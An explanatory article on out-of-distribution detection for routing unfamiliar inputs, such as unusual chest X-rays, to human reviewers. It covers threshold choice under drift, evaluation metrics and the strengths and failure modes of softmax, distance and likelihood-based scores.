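# Out-of-distribution detection thresholds for human handoff, and whether they hold as deployed systems drift

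## Handing unfamiliar inputs to a person: scores, thresholds and drift

Out-of-distribution detection methods try to identify individual inputs that are unlike the data on which a machine-learning model was trained and tested. They are needed because an ordinary classifier assigns a label to every input, however unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that sorts cats from dogs, which may confidently label an airplane because it happens to share some feature that separates the two animals. A safer design lets the system decline to label an input and pass it to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on models that can decline back to 1970 and distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the model cannot tell the known classes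 apart, from novelty rejection, for inputs too dissimilar to anything in the training data. Handing unfamiliar inputs to a person is a form of novelty rejection.

### A model, a score, a threshold and a reviewer

A hospital network might run 10,000 chest X-rays a day through a model that classifies each one as normal, pneumonia, or fluid around the lungs. X-rays of these kinds are in-distribution, or familiar, if they come from patients and machines like those used for training and validation. An X-ray that shows a tumour is out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, because the model has no class for it. A knee X-ray sent to the wrong queue is also OOD.

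Alongside each answer the system computes an OOD score, a number meant to be higher the more unfamiliar the film is. Some methods take it from the model's confidence in its own answer, others from the film's distance to the training films. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for such scores, write the rule as "OOD if S(x) ≥ λ", where S(x) is the score of input x and λ is the threshold. If the score reaches λ, a radiologist reads the film. Otherwise the model's answer stands. (Several papers flip the sign, so that a high score means familiar, which only reverses the inequality.)

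The same arrangement also appears outside hospitals. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) describes a monitor that sends novel or borderline recordings to review and accepts the detector's verdict on the rest. The worst outcome is a "wrongly trusted" recording, one that the detector misjudges and the monitor does not send to review.

A handoff error is either a false alarm, such as sending the radiologist an ordinary pneumonia film, or a miss, such as accepting the tumour film and reporting "normal". The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the system hands off. The miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts, and the detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it hands off, so a miss rate of 20% means a detection rate of 80%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. In *Taming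 False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) regard misses as the more serious error in medicine. When a brain scan is in doubt, they would rather have an expert look at it than have the model name a disease. They also note that sending every scan to the expert would eliminate misses but make the model useless.

Developers usually fix the threshold before deployment, using a calibration set of familiar inputs held back from training. Unfamiliar inputs are much harder to collect beforehand because nobody knows what will turn up. Expecting the false-alarm rate from the calibration set to hold in the hospital requires assuming that the calibration films and newly arriving familiar films are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. This may be roughly true the day after validation,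 but it is much less likely after three years and two equipment purchases.

### How the inputs drift

Drift is a change over time in the distribution of inputs a deployed system receives. The most basic distinction is between covariate shift and semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change in appearance or frequency, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. If the hospital network takes over a geriatric clinic, more of the chest films will come from older patients, but a film that shows pneumonia should still be labeled pneumonia. Under semantic shift, inputs appear that belong to none of the model's classes, as when a lung disease that was absent from the training data reaches the region.

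Acquisition shift is covariate shift caused by a change of scanner, sensor, settings or processing software. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of a brain-tumour model developed on high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scans and then used with conventional 1.5-tesla scanners, which produce different images of the same anatomy.

In label shift, also called prevalence shift, the proportions of known classes change but each class looks the same. A bad influenza winter might triple the share of chest X-rays that show pneumonia without changing how pneumonia looks on them. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes label shift as a difference between two settings in the distribution of labels, P(Y), while the distribution of images within each label, P(X|Y), stays the same.

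The distinctions matter because the right response and the right repair depend on what has changed. A film with no correct class ought to go to the radiologist. It is far less clear that a film that merely looks a little different should go too. As Zhang and colleagues put it, a blurry dog is still a dog, and a classifier that can still name it does not need help. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) points out that a light adjustment of the model's outputs often corrects for prevalence shift but can badly degrade the model if the real cause was a covariate shift. The paper adds that the two can be hard to tell apart, since a change in image characteristics may move the model's outputs much as a change in disease frequency does. Both shifts can also happen at once.

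If doctors revise the diagnostic criteria, the right answer for a given film changes without the film changing, so no score computed from the films alone could detect the revision.

### Five things a threshold can mean

Suppose the network settles on a threshold of 0.7. By itself the number tells the radiologists nothing. What they, or the hospital's management, presumably want to know is one of these:

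- the false-alarm rate;
- the miss rate;
- the handoff rate, meaning the share of all inputs sent to a person, which sets the reviewers' workload;
- the share of handoffs that were warranted, in that the input really was unfamiliar;
- the error rate among the inputs that the system accepted.

People switch between these when they say that a threshold "works". The last is a separate aim. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) contrast monitors that look for out-of-distribution inputs with monitors that look for inputs the model gets wrong. They note that models usually get some familiar inputs wrong too, since classifiers are rarely perfect. An OOD threshold that caught every out-of-distribution input would still let through every mistake the model makes on ordinary films that score as familiar.

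Simple arithmetic connects the first four. The stream is a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so

**handoff rate = (share unfamiliar × detection rate) + (share familiar × false-alarm rate)**

and the warranted share is the first product divided by the whole. Statisticians call that quotient precision, and *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same expression for detectors of a quite different kind.

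If 1% of the 10,000 daily films are unfamiliar, and the system catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of familiar films, then radiologists receive 80 of the 100 unfamiliar films and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 14% of these 575 daily handoffs are warranted. Although both error rates seem reasonable, the detector produces about six false alarms for every unfamiliar film it catches, because familiar films are so much more common.

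Now suppose a new scanner doubles the false-alarm rate to 10% but doesn't change the detection rate. The radiologists receive 990 familiar films and the same 80 unfamiliar ones, which is nearly twice as much work as before. Only 7.5% of these 1,070 handoffs are warranted.

Raising the threshold can bring the workload back to 575, but it also lowers the detection rate, by an amount that depends on how the two groups' scores overlap. Here we assume that detection falls from 80% to 65%. The table compares this case with another kind of drift, an outbreak that raises the unfamiliar share from 1% to 3% without changing either group's scores. For the bottom row, we assume that, among the films it accepts, the model misreads 3% of the familiar ones and all of the unfamiliar ones, because it has no correct class for them.

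| | At validation | New scanner, same threshold | New scanner, threshold raised | Outbreak, same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 10% | 5.2% | 5% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Handoffs per day | 575 | 1,070 | 575 | 725 |
| Warranted share of handoffs | 14% | 7.5% | 11% | 33% |
| Error rate among accepted films | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.4% | 3.6% |

In the outbreak both error rates stay the same, but everything else changes. The number of unfamiliar films the system misses triples from 20 to 60 a day, even though the warranted share has more than doubled and the radiologists might feel that the system has improved. Raising the threshold returns the workload to its earlier level, but 35 unfamiliar films a day then get a wrong answer. In general, a threshold is a single number, while the five quantities also depend on the scores of familiar inputs, the scores of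 unfamiliar inputs, the proportion between the two kinds of input and the accuracy of the model. When any of those changes, someone can usually choose a new threshold that restores one of the five quantities, but it would restore the others only by luck.

The percentages can be just as small with real data as with the invented numbers. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports on a hospital model that raises alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scores patients for risk rather than unfamiliarity, but the same arithmetic applies. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospitalizations, and the alerts caught 62% of those cases but also went off for 12.4% of the patients without sepsis. With these figures, the formula gives a share of correct alerts between 14% and 15%, and the observed share was 14.5%.

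The warranted share can also differ greatly between settings. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), the same detector had an average precision of 0.955 on two pools of data made up mostly or entirely of genuine targets, but 0.183 on a third pool where about a tenth were targets. The formula predicts 0.177 for the third pool, given its proportion of targets. Quoting "95% precision" as a property of the detector would therefore overstate its precision on that pool by a factor of about five.

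Workload can change just as much. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

### Why AUROC is no help here

Most papers on OOD scores lead with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. A value of 100% means perfect ranking, and 50% is no better than chance. AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold or on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so it cannot determine any of the five quantities above.

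AUROC can also stay the same while the results at a fixed threshold change. Suppose a software update adds 0.2 to the score of every film. The films keep their order, so AUROC does not change, but every familiar film that used to score between 0.5 and 0.7 now goes to a radiologist. Something similar seems to have happened at one of the two hospitals in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, which follows three risk models with fixed thresholds over several years. AUROC and the incidence of disease stayed similar there, while the alert rate rose gradually and false alerts clearly increased. At the other hospital, the alert rate stayed stable.

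A high AUROC is still useful. According to Dang and colleagues, it suggests that a good threshold exists but doesn't ensure that it is easy to find. A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many unfamiliar inputs at a given threshold, as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) show in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. They took a published detector for small photographs, set one threshold that gave a 5% false-alarm rate, and tested it on three collections of unfamiliar images. The miss rate was 4% on one collection, 11% on another and 51% on the third, which consists of house numbers. The corresponding AUROCs were 99%, 98% and 90%, and even 90% would look good in most papers. They also object that benchmarks often let the threshold vary with each unfamiliar dataset, whereas a deployed system must use one threshold for all inputs.

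The gap between how well a detector ranks inputs and how much work it creates for reviewers is even wider when the events are rare. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video at ten frames a second, or 36,000 frames an hour. Even when training and test footage came from the same dataset, the threshold that caught 90% of the unusual frames produced a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour, more than any human reviewer could check.

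### Two opposite errors under one name

Papers often also report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95), which measures performance at a single operating point. The term has two meanings because authors disagree about which inputs count as positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers treat familiar inputs as positive, others treat unfamiliar inputs as positive, and a few never specify.

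Papers define "false positive" in two conflicting ways, and both definitions were still in use in 2026. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats familiar inputs as positive, so a false positive is a missed detection, an unfamiliar image that passes for a familiar one. Vishwakarma and colleagues and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) use the term the same way. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, treats anomalies as positive, so its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that raise an alarm. Zhang and colleagues also count unfamiliar inputs as positive.

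For the hospital network, a reported FPR95 of 60% means very different results depending on which films count as positives. If unfamiliar films are the positives, the system catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar films each day but also hands off 60% of the familiar ones, for a total of 6,035 handoffs, which would swamp the radiologists. If familiar films are the positives, it hands off only 5% of the familiar films but misses 60 of the unfamiliar ones, for a total of 535 handoffs. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite benchmark results in this range, where a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs also accepts between 60% and 96% of unfamiliar ones. The terms "false-alarm rate" and "miss rate" avoid the confusion over which films are the positives.

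### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about which score should trigger the handoff. The main candidates are softmax confidence, which reflects how sure the model is of its label, and density or distance scores, which reflect how far an input lies from the training data. Li and colleagues argue that neither directly measures whether the input came from a different distribution. Researchers also disagree about what to do with the threshold once drift begins. A hospital can keep it, or keep it and monitor it until someone revalidates the system. It can also recalibrate, changing the threshold or remapping the scores after deployment to restore an intended rate, using either unlabelled data or the reviewers' verdicts. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that both kinds of recalibration are difficult because automatic adaptation raises safety concerns in a clinic and physicians'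 time is scarce. Its method allows physicians to review at most 5% of cases. For the hospital network, that would be 500 films a day, fewer than the 575 it hands off before any drift.

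## Softmax confidence and density scores: how each works and the case for each

The early and middle layers of a neural-network classifier turn the pixels of a chest film into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called features. The last layer combines the features into one number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax confidence and related scores use the logits or probabilities, while density and distance scores use the features or the pixels. For every score below, a higher value still means a more unfamiliar film.

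### Three scores from the same logits

If f_k is the logit of class k for input x, the softmax probability of that class is

**p(k|x) = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_j)**

where the sum runs over all classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these probabilities to detect both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. Subtracting it from one gives the softmax score:

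**softmax score = 1 − max p(k|x)**

Two later scores skip the conversion to probabilities. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, take the negative of the largest logit. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a quantity called the energy, which draws on all the logits:

**maximum-logit score = −max f_k**

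**energy score = −log Σ exp(f_j)**

The table applies all three to invented films. Film B has the same logits as film A, except that each is lower by 5.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (normal, pneumonia, fluid) | 2, 8, 5 | −3, 3, 0 | 2, 8, 8 |
| Largest probability | 95.0% | 95.0% | 49.9% |
| Softmax score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Maximum-logit score | −8 | −3 | −8 |
| Energy score | −8.05 | −3.05 | −8.69 |

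For film A, the largest probability is 1/(1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁶), or 0.950. Film B has the same largest probability because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The other two scores are 5 higher for film B. A threshold of −5 on either of them would send film B to a radiologist and accept film A, but no threshold on the softmax score could separate the two. Liu and colleagues show a real pair that is nearly as extreme. Their classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a familiar photograph a confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

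Film C has strong evidence for both pneumonia and fluid. It could be an ordinary film of a patient with both, but its softmax score is ten times that of film A. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same problem in classifiers with hundreds of similar classes, where a familiar image can get low confidence only because its exact class is hard to determine. They also point out that softmax doesn't naturally apply when several labels can be right at once. Sending film C to a radiologist may still be a good idea, but it would be ambiguity rejection rather than novelty rejection.

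The log of the largest probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. For film A, that is −8.05 + 8 = −0.05, and e⁻⁰·⁰⁵ is 0.95. Liu and colleagues argue that this sum is the problem with softmax confidence, because familiar inputs tend to have a low energy and a high largest logit, and adding the two cancels much of the information.

They also describe energy as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs, which seems too strong for an ordinary classifier. The standard training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit of a film would change its energy but not the loss. Training does tend to raise the correct logit on familiar inputs, which may be why energy works as well as it does, but this tendency is empirical and could fail on a particular model. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) likewise treats the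 match between energy and density as an ideal.

In a second version, Liu and colleagues create the gap deliberately by fine-tuning the classifier to give low energy to familiar images and high energy to a large collection of unrelated ones. According to *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the best possible energy after this fine-tuning is a linear function of the probability that an input came from the familiar set rather than the collection. The score therefore depends on which unrelated images the developer chose.

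### What softmax confidence has going for it

The most obvious advantage of softmax confidence is that the hospital needs no second model or stored films, because the classifier already computes the probabilities. Softmax confidence also works when a vendor's product reports only probabilities. The maximum logit and the energy can't be computed from probabilities alone, because the probabilities determine the logits only up to an unknown constant, and that constant distinguished film A from film B.

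Softmax confidence also tracks the model's own errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how often a correctly classified example had higher confidence than a misclassified one. The figure was 97% for handwritten digits, 93% for CIFAR-10, 87% for CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred classes, and 82% for classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. This matters a great deal if the hospital cares most about the error rate among accepted X-rays. A faint pneumonia that the model mistakes for a normal chest may lie close to many training X-rays, so there is no obvious reason for its distance score to be high, but the model's confidence may well be low.

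However, *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (2020) fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions (bell curves in many dimensions) to a classifier's features and reports that ordinary misclassified inputs also tend to fall in low-density regions, so density scores can help flag these errors too.

Softmax confidence is not a reliable estimate of the probability of being right. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the average confidence on wrong answers was 86% for digits, 80% for CIFAR-10 and 66% for CIFAR-100. Random noise fed to the digit classifier got an average confidence of 91%, but the AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because real digits usually got a confidence even closer to 100%. A developer who set the threshold from a calibration set could therefore catch much of the noise, while a round number such as 50% would let nearly everything through.

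The ranking gets worse when unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones. A model that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text averaged 93% confidence on blog posts, and the AUROC for telling the two apart was only 61%. Even so, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) called the softmax baseline nontrivial to surpass, five years after its introduction.

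### High confidence far from the data

The main conceptual objection to softmax confidence is a theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). The theorem concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

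Multiplying almost any input by a growing number α eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, where each logit changes linearly with α. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, and the largest probability approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would have such identical weights. With two classes whose logits are 0.3α and 0.1α, the gap is 2 at α = 10, for a confidence of 88%. At α = 50 the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%. If the logits are divided by a constant "temperature", a common adjustment, confidence still approaches 100%, but more slowly.

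Using the maximum logit or the energy doesn't solve this problem in general. In the two-class example, the maximum-logit score falls from −3 to −15 as α goes from 10 to 50, so the input looks more familiar the farther away it moves. Hein and colleagues conclude more broadly that techniques that operate on the classifier's output can't identify these inputs.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, and Hein and colleagues concede that it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between fixed limits. High confidence on noise images is still possible, as the digit classifier showed, but it isn't inevitable. The theorem seems a greater concern for hospital models that read laboratory values or sensor measurements, where a broken instrument or a wrong unit could multiply a number by a thousand.

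Changes to a network's training or design can also reduce overconfidence. Hein and colleagues train the network to give roughly equal probabilities to all classes on noise images and on slightly altered versions of them chosen to provoke the highest confidence. They report lower confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, with a similar error rate on the original task. They also prove that an older design, the radial basis function network, approaches equal probabilities far from its training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that in ReLU networks this class dominates the known ones far from the data. All of these methods require the developer to retrain or redesign the model, so a hospital that bought a finished one couldn't use them, and the score would no longer be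 available without extra work.

### Distances between features

Density and distance scores start from the training films. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run the training inputs through a finished classifier and record the features just before the last layer. They then compute the average feature vector of each class, μ_c, and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around those averages and which of them vary together. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) writes the resulting score as the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any class average:

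**Mahalanobis score = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)**

where z is the feature vector of the new input.

For a small example, suppose there are only two features and two equally common classes. Normal films average (2, 3) and pneumonia films average (7, 6). Each feature has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so within a class the two usually rise and fall together. For a film that differs from a class average by (a, b), the formula becomes

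**(a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36**

A new film has features (3, 2). It differs from the normal average by (1, −1), which gives 3.6/0.36 = 10, and from the pneumonia average by (−4, −4), which gives 6.4/0.36 = 17.8. The score is the smaller of the two, 10. A film at (3, 4) would be just as far from the normal average in straight-line distance, but it would score only 1.1 because it differs in a direction in which normal films often vary. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, about 5% of familiar films score above 6 and fewer than 1% above 10, so the film at (3, 2) is quite unusual.

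Lee and colleagues justify their method by showing that a softmax classifier is mathematically equivalent to one that assumes Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. In such a classifier, the log of the odds between two equally common classes is half the difference between the input's squared distances to them. For this film, that is (17.8 − 10)/2 = 3.9, so the classifier assigns a 98% probability to the film being normal.

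This is the best argument for density scores. Softmax confidence compares the distances to the known classes with each other, while the Mahalanobis score uses the smallest distance itself. A knee X-ray might resemble a normal chest far more than it resembles pneumonia while resembling neither very much. The classifier can then be confidently wrong, and a score that asks about the input can still flag it. The same holds in Hein and colleagues' thought experiment. As α grows, the features generally run off along a straight line too, so the squared distance increases roughly with the square of α while softmax confidence approaches 100%. (The features do have to record what is odd about the input, and Li and colleagues object that a classifier may never have learned to.)

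Equivalence between the two classifiers doesn't prove that the features are Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues say only that they might be. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a standard statistical test and found that the features in their classes were not. Their alternative makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They store the feature vector of every training image, scale each to length one, and measure the ordinary distance from the new input to its k-th nearest neighbour:

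**nearest-neighbour score = distance from z/‖z‖ to the k-th nearest stored vector**

Suppose a new film has features (3, 4) and three stored films have features (6, 8), (4, 3) and (5, 0). After scaling, the new film is at (0.6, 0.8) and the stored ones are at (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The distances are 0, 0.28 and 0.89, so with k = 2 the score is 0.28. Sun and colleagues use k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100.

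Sun and colleagues found that distances between the features of a standard classifier did not work well without this scaling. But scaling also discards the length of the feature vector, so the first stored film is at a distance of zero even though its features are twice as large. Two vectors of length one can be at most 2 apart, so this score, unlike the Mahalanobis score, can't keep growing as an input moves away.

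Some methods combine the two families. Virtual-logit Matching (ViM), for example, uses the features to compute an extra "virtual" logit and compares it with the ordinary ones. Combining them should help if features and logits fail on different inputs, but in Li and colleagues' tests, neither ViM nor a plain sum of the softmax and Mahalanobis scores consistently outperformed its components.

### Generative models and the likelihood paradox

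One could also skip the classifier and estimate the density of the films directly. A generative model learns the distribution of its training data, often in order to produce new examples, and many such models can also compute the likelihood p(x) of a given input. A natural score is then

**likelihood score = −log p(x)**

A density score needs no labels, and in principle it measures the right thing, which is how probable such a film is among the training films. But it can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.464 bits per pixel value on average and house numbers scored 2.389, where a lower score means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per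 image. The typical house number therefore gets a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than the typical CIFAR-10 photograph, even though the model was trained on nothing like it.

A few outliers can't explain this, because the whole distribution of house-number scores is shifted. A hospital with such a detector would hand off its ordinary films before the strange ones. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect in two other types of generative model and other image collections. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave 2.958 bits to new clothing and 1.833 to handwritten digits. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. It does not occur in reverse, however, as a model trained on house numbers does not rate the CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely than house numbers.

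The asymmetry may help explain the paradox. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) observes that the unexpectedly high likelihoods go especially to data simpler than the training set. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) finds the paradox in diffusion models too, and cites evidence that likelihood closely follows how much an ordinary image compressor can shrink the picture. This is a problem for the radiologists because a nearly blank film from a failed exposure is both useless and very simple. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that the paradox is rare in tabular data.

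Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that in many dimensions, the region of highest density can contain almost none of the probability. A standard Gaussian distribution with 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but almost every sample from it lies about √3,072, or 55, units away. The density at that distance is lower by a factor of e¹⁵³⁶, but the volume is so much larger that it contains practically all the probability. Even a perfect model of the training data could therefore assign its highest density to an image that it would almost never produce.

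The other explanation is that the models are wrong. If the data form two clusters around −1 and +1, the best-fitting single bell curve peaks at 0, where there are hardly any data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) uses an example of this kind and argues that image models are probably misspecified too. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) questions why anyone who distrusts a neural network's labels on unfamiliar inputs should trust a neural network's densities on them. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues, however, that the failures do not clearly show that a model is badly calibrated. The distinction matters because better models might fix the likelihood score if the current ones are wrong, but even a perfect model would need a different score if density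 is the wrong quantity.

### Likelihood ratios, typicality tests and their limits

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the problem outside images, in a model of bacterial DNA. The likelihood of a DNA sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, a background property that says little about the species. Their remedy uses two models. They train one normally, and they train a background model on sequences in which they have replaced letters at random, usually 10% to 20% of them. The background model still learns the general composition but loses the specific patterns. The score is

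**likelihood-ratio score = log p_background(x) − log p(x)**

Suppose an ordinary film has a log-likelihood of −900 under the main model and −950 under the background model, while a nearly blank film has −600 and −605. By likelihood alone, the blank film scores 600 and the ordinary film 900, so the blank film looks more familiar. The ratio scores are −50 for the ordinary film and −5 for the blank one, so the blank film now correctly looks less familiar. On the DNA data, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, which is a clear improvement but still well short of reliable.

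The typicality test comes from the authors of the original paradox. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, accept the explanation about high-dimensional density. They note that an entirely black image had the highest density of any input tried on the clothing model, although the model never produced one. They therefore treat a likelihood that is too high as just as suspicious as one that is too low:

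**typicality score = | −log p(x) − H |**

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. For the CIFAR-10 model H was 3.386 bits per pixel value, so the average house number is off by 1.0 and the average new photograph by only 0.08.

These are averages, and individual images vary much more, so the experiments tested small batches. With a threshold that flagged about 1% of familiar batches, the test caught 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. A hospital could perhaps use batches of ten to detect that a scanner had changed, but not to decide which film to hand over to a human.

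The test failed to detect some unfamiliar data. A model trained on celebrity faces gave faces and CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same range of likelihoods, so no test based on likelihood alone could separate them. A different type of model, trained on clothing, had the same problem with pictures of typed letters, and the test flagged only 1% of batches, even with 25 pictures in each. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that this limitation seems worse than the one they first reported.

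In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) find that the typicality test and a related method still inherit biases from the likelihood. They also object that likelihood ratios need a background model, which may be hard to construct, that corrections for image complexity need a suitable compression program, and that another alternative has to fine-tune the model again for every new input. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) adds that nearly all these methods reduce the model's evidence to one or a few numbers derived from the overall likelihood.

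Bomatter and colleagues propose using a generative model to convert each image back into the random noise from which the model would have produced it, then testing that noise instead of using the likelihood. For a familiar image, the 3,072 noise values should look like independent draws from a standard bell curve, so the method tests whether they have the right distribution and whether they are correlated. In their comparisons, it did better than likelihood and typicality. They also cite a warning that benchmark results can depend on how images are resized. A score based on diffusion models separated CIFAR-10 photographs from celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.999 when the experimenters enlarged the smaller images, but 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. The score was apparently detecting blur. Hospital software that resizes films could therefore change such a score without any change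 in the patients.

### What each score keeps from the training data

All these scores depend on the training data through the network's weights. Some also depend on separate statistics that the developer computes once and stores. Those statistics describe the old scanner and patients, and they don't change when the inputs do.

| Score | Stored statistics, apart from network weights |
|---|---|
| Softmax, maximum logit, energy | None |
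| Mahalanobis | Average features of each class and one covariance matrix |
| Nearest neighbour | Features of every training input |
| Likelihood | None, but the generative model itself is an estimate of the training distribution |
| Likelihood ratio | None, but there are two such models |
| Typicality | Average log-likelihood of the training data |

With 512 features and CIFAR-10's ten classes and 50,000 training images, the Mahalanobis score requires storing about 270,000 numbers and the nearest-neighbour score 25.6 million. Sun and colleagues point out that modern software can search far larger collections in milliseconds, so a hospital may find it harder to get permission to keep data derived from former patients than to search it.

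The two-feature example shows how a stored statistic becomes outdated. A threshold of 6 on the Mahalanobis score gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Suppose a new scanner leaves the class averages unchanged but spreads the features of ordinary films 20% more widely. The stored covariance matrix still describes the old spread, so squared distances grow by a factor of 1.44 and the false-alarm rate rises to about 12.5%, even though nothing about the patients has changed. With nearest neighbours, the stored collection becomes outdated because it contains no films from the new scanner.

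Softmax confidence has no covariance matrix to become outdated, but the new scanner can still affect it by changing the features that enter the last layer. That layer's weights still come from the old films, so the model's confidence may go up or down. Repairing the softmax score itself would mean changing the network, whereas a developer can replace the density score's stored statistics without retraining. Lee and colleagues do something similar when they add a new class to a finished model, computing its average from a set of labelled examples and updating the covariance matrix.

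The threshold for every score is also a stored statistic. If a developer sets it to hand off 5% of the calibration films, it is the 95th percentile of those films' scores, so it depends on the scanners and patients of that time.

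## How the scores compare when familiar inputs change in appearance

Which score should trigger the handoff depends on which films the hospital wants its radiologists to review. In new-class detection, the system should hand off every input that belongs to none of the model's classes. In failure detection, it should hand off every input that the model gets wrong. Some researchers pursue a third aim, which could be called shift detection, where the system should hand off anything that departs from the training data, including a familiar class that has changed in appearance. The table shows what should happen to five films under each aim.

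| Film | New-class detection | Failure detection | Shift detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pneumonia, read correctly | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Clear pneumonia, misread | Accept | Hand off | Accept |
| Blurred pneumonia, read correctly | Accept | Accept | Hand off |
| Blurred pneumonia, misread | Accept | Hand off | Hand off |
| Tumour | Hand off | Hand off | Hand off |

Most of the disagreement is over the blurred films. In new-class detection they always count as familiar, because pneumonia is a known class. In failure detection they count as acceptable only if the model reads them correctly, so the same film can be acceptable for a good model and not for a poor one. In shift detection they should be flagged whether or not the model reads them correctly. Sending a blurred but correctly read film to a radiologist is therefore a false alarm under the first two aims and a correct detection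 under the third.

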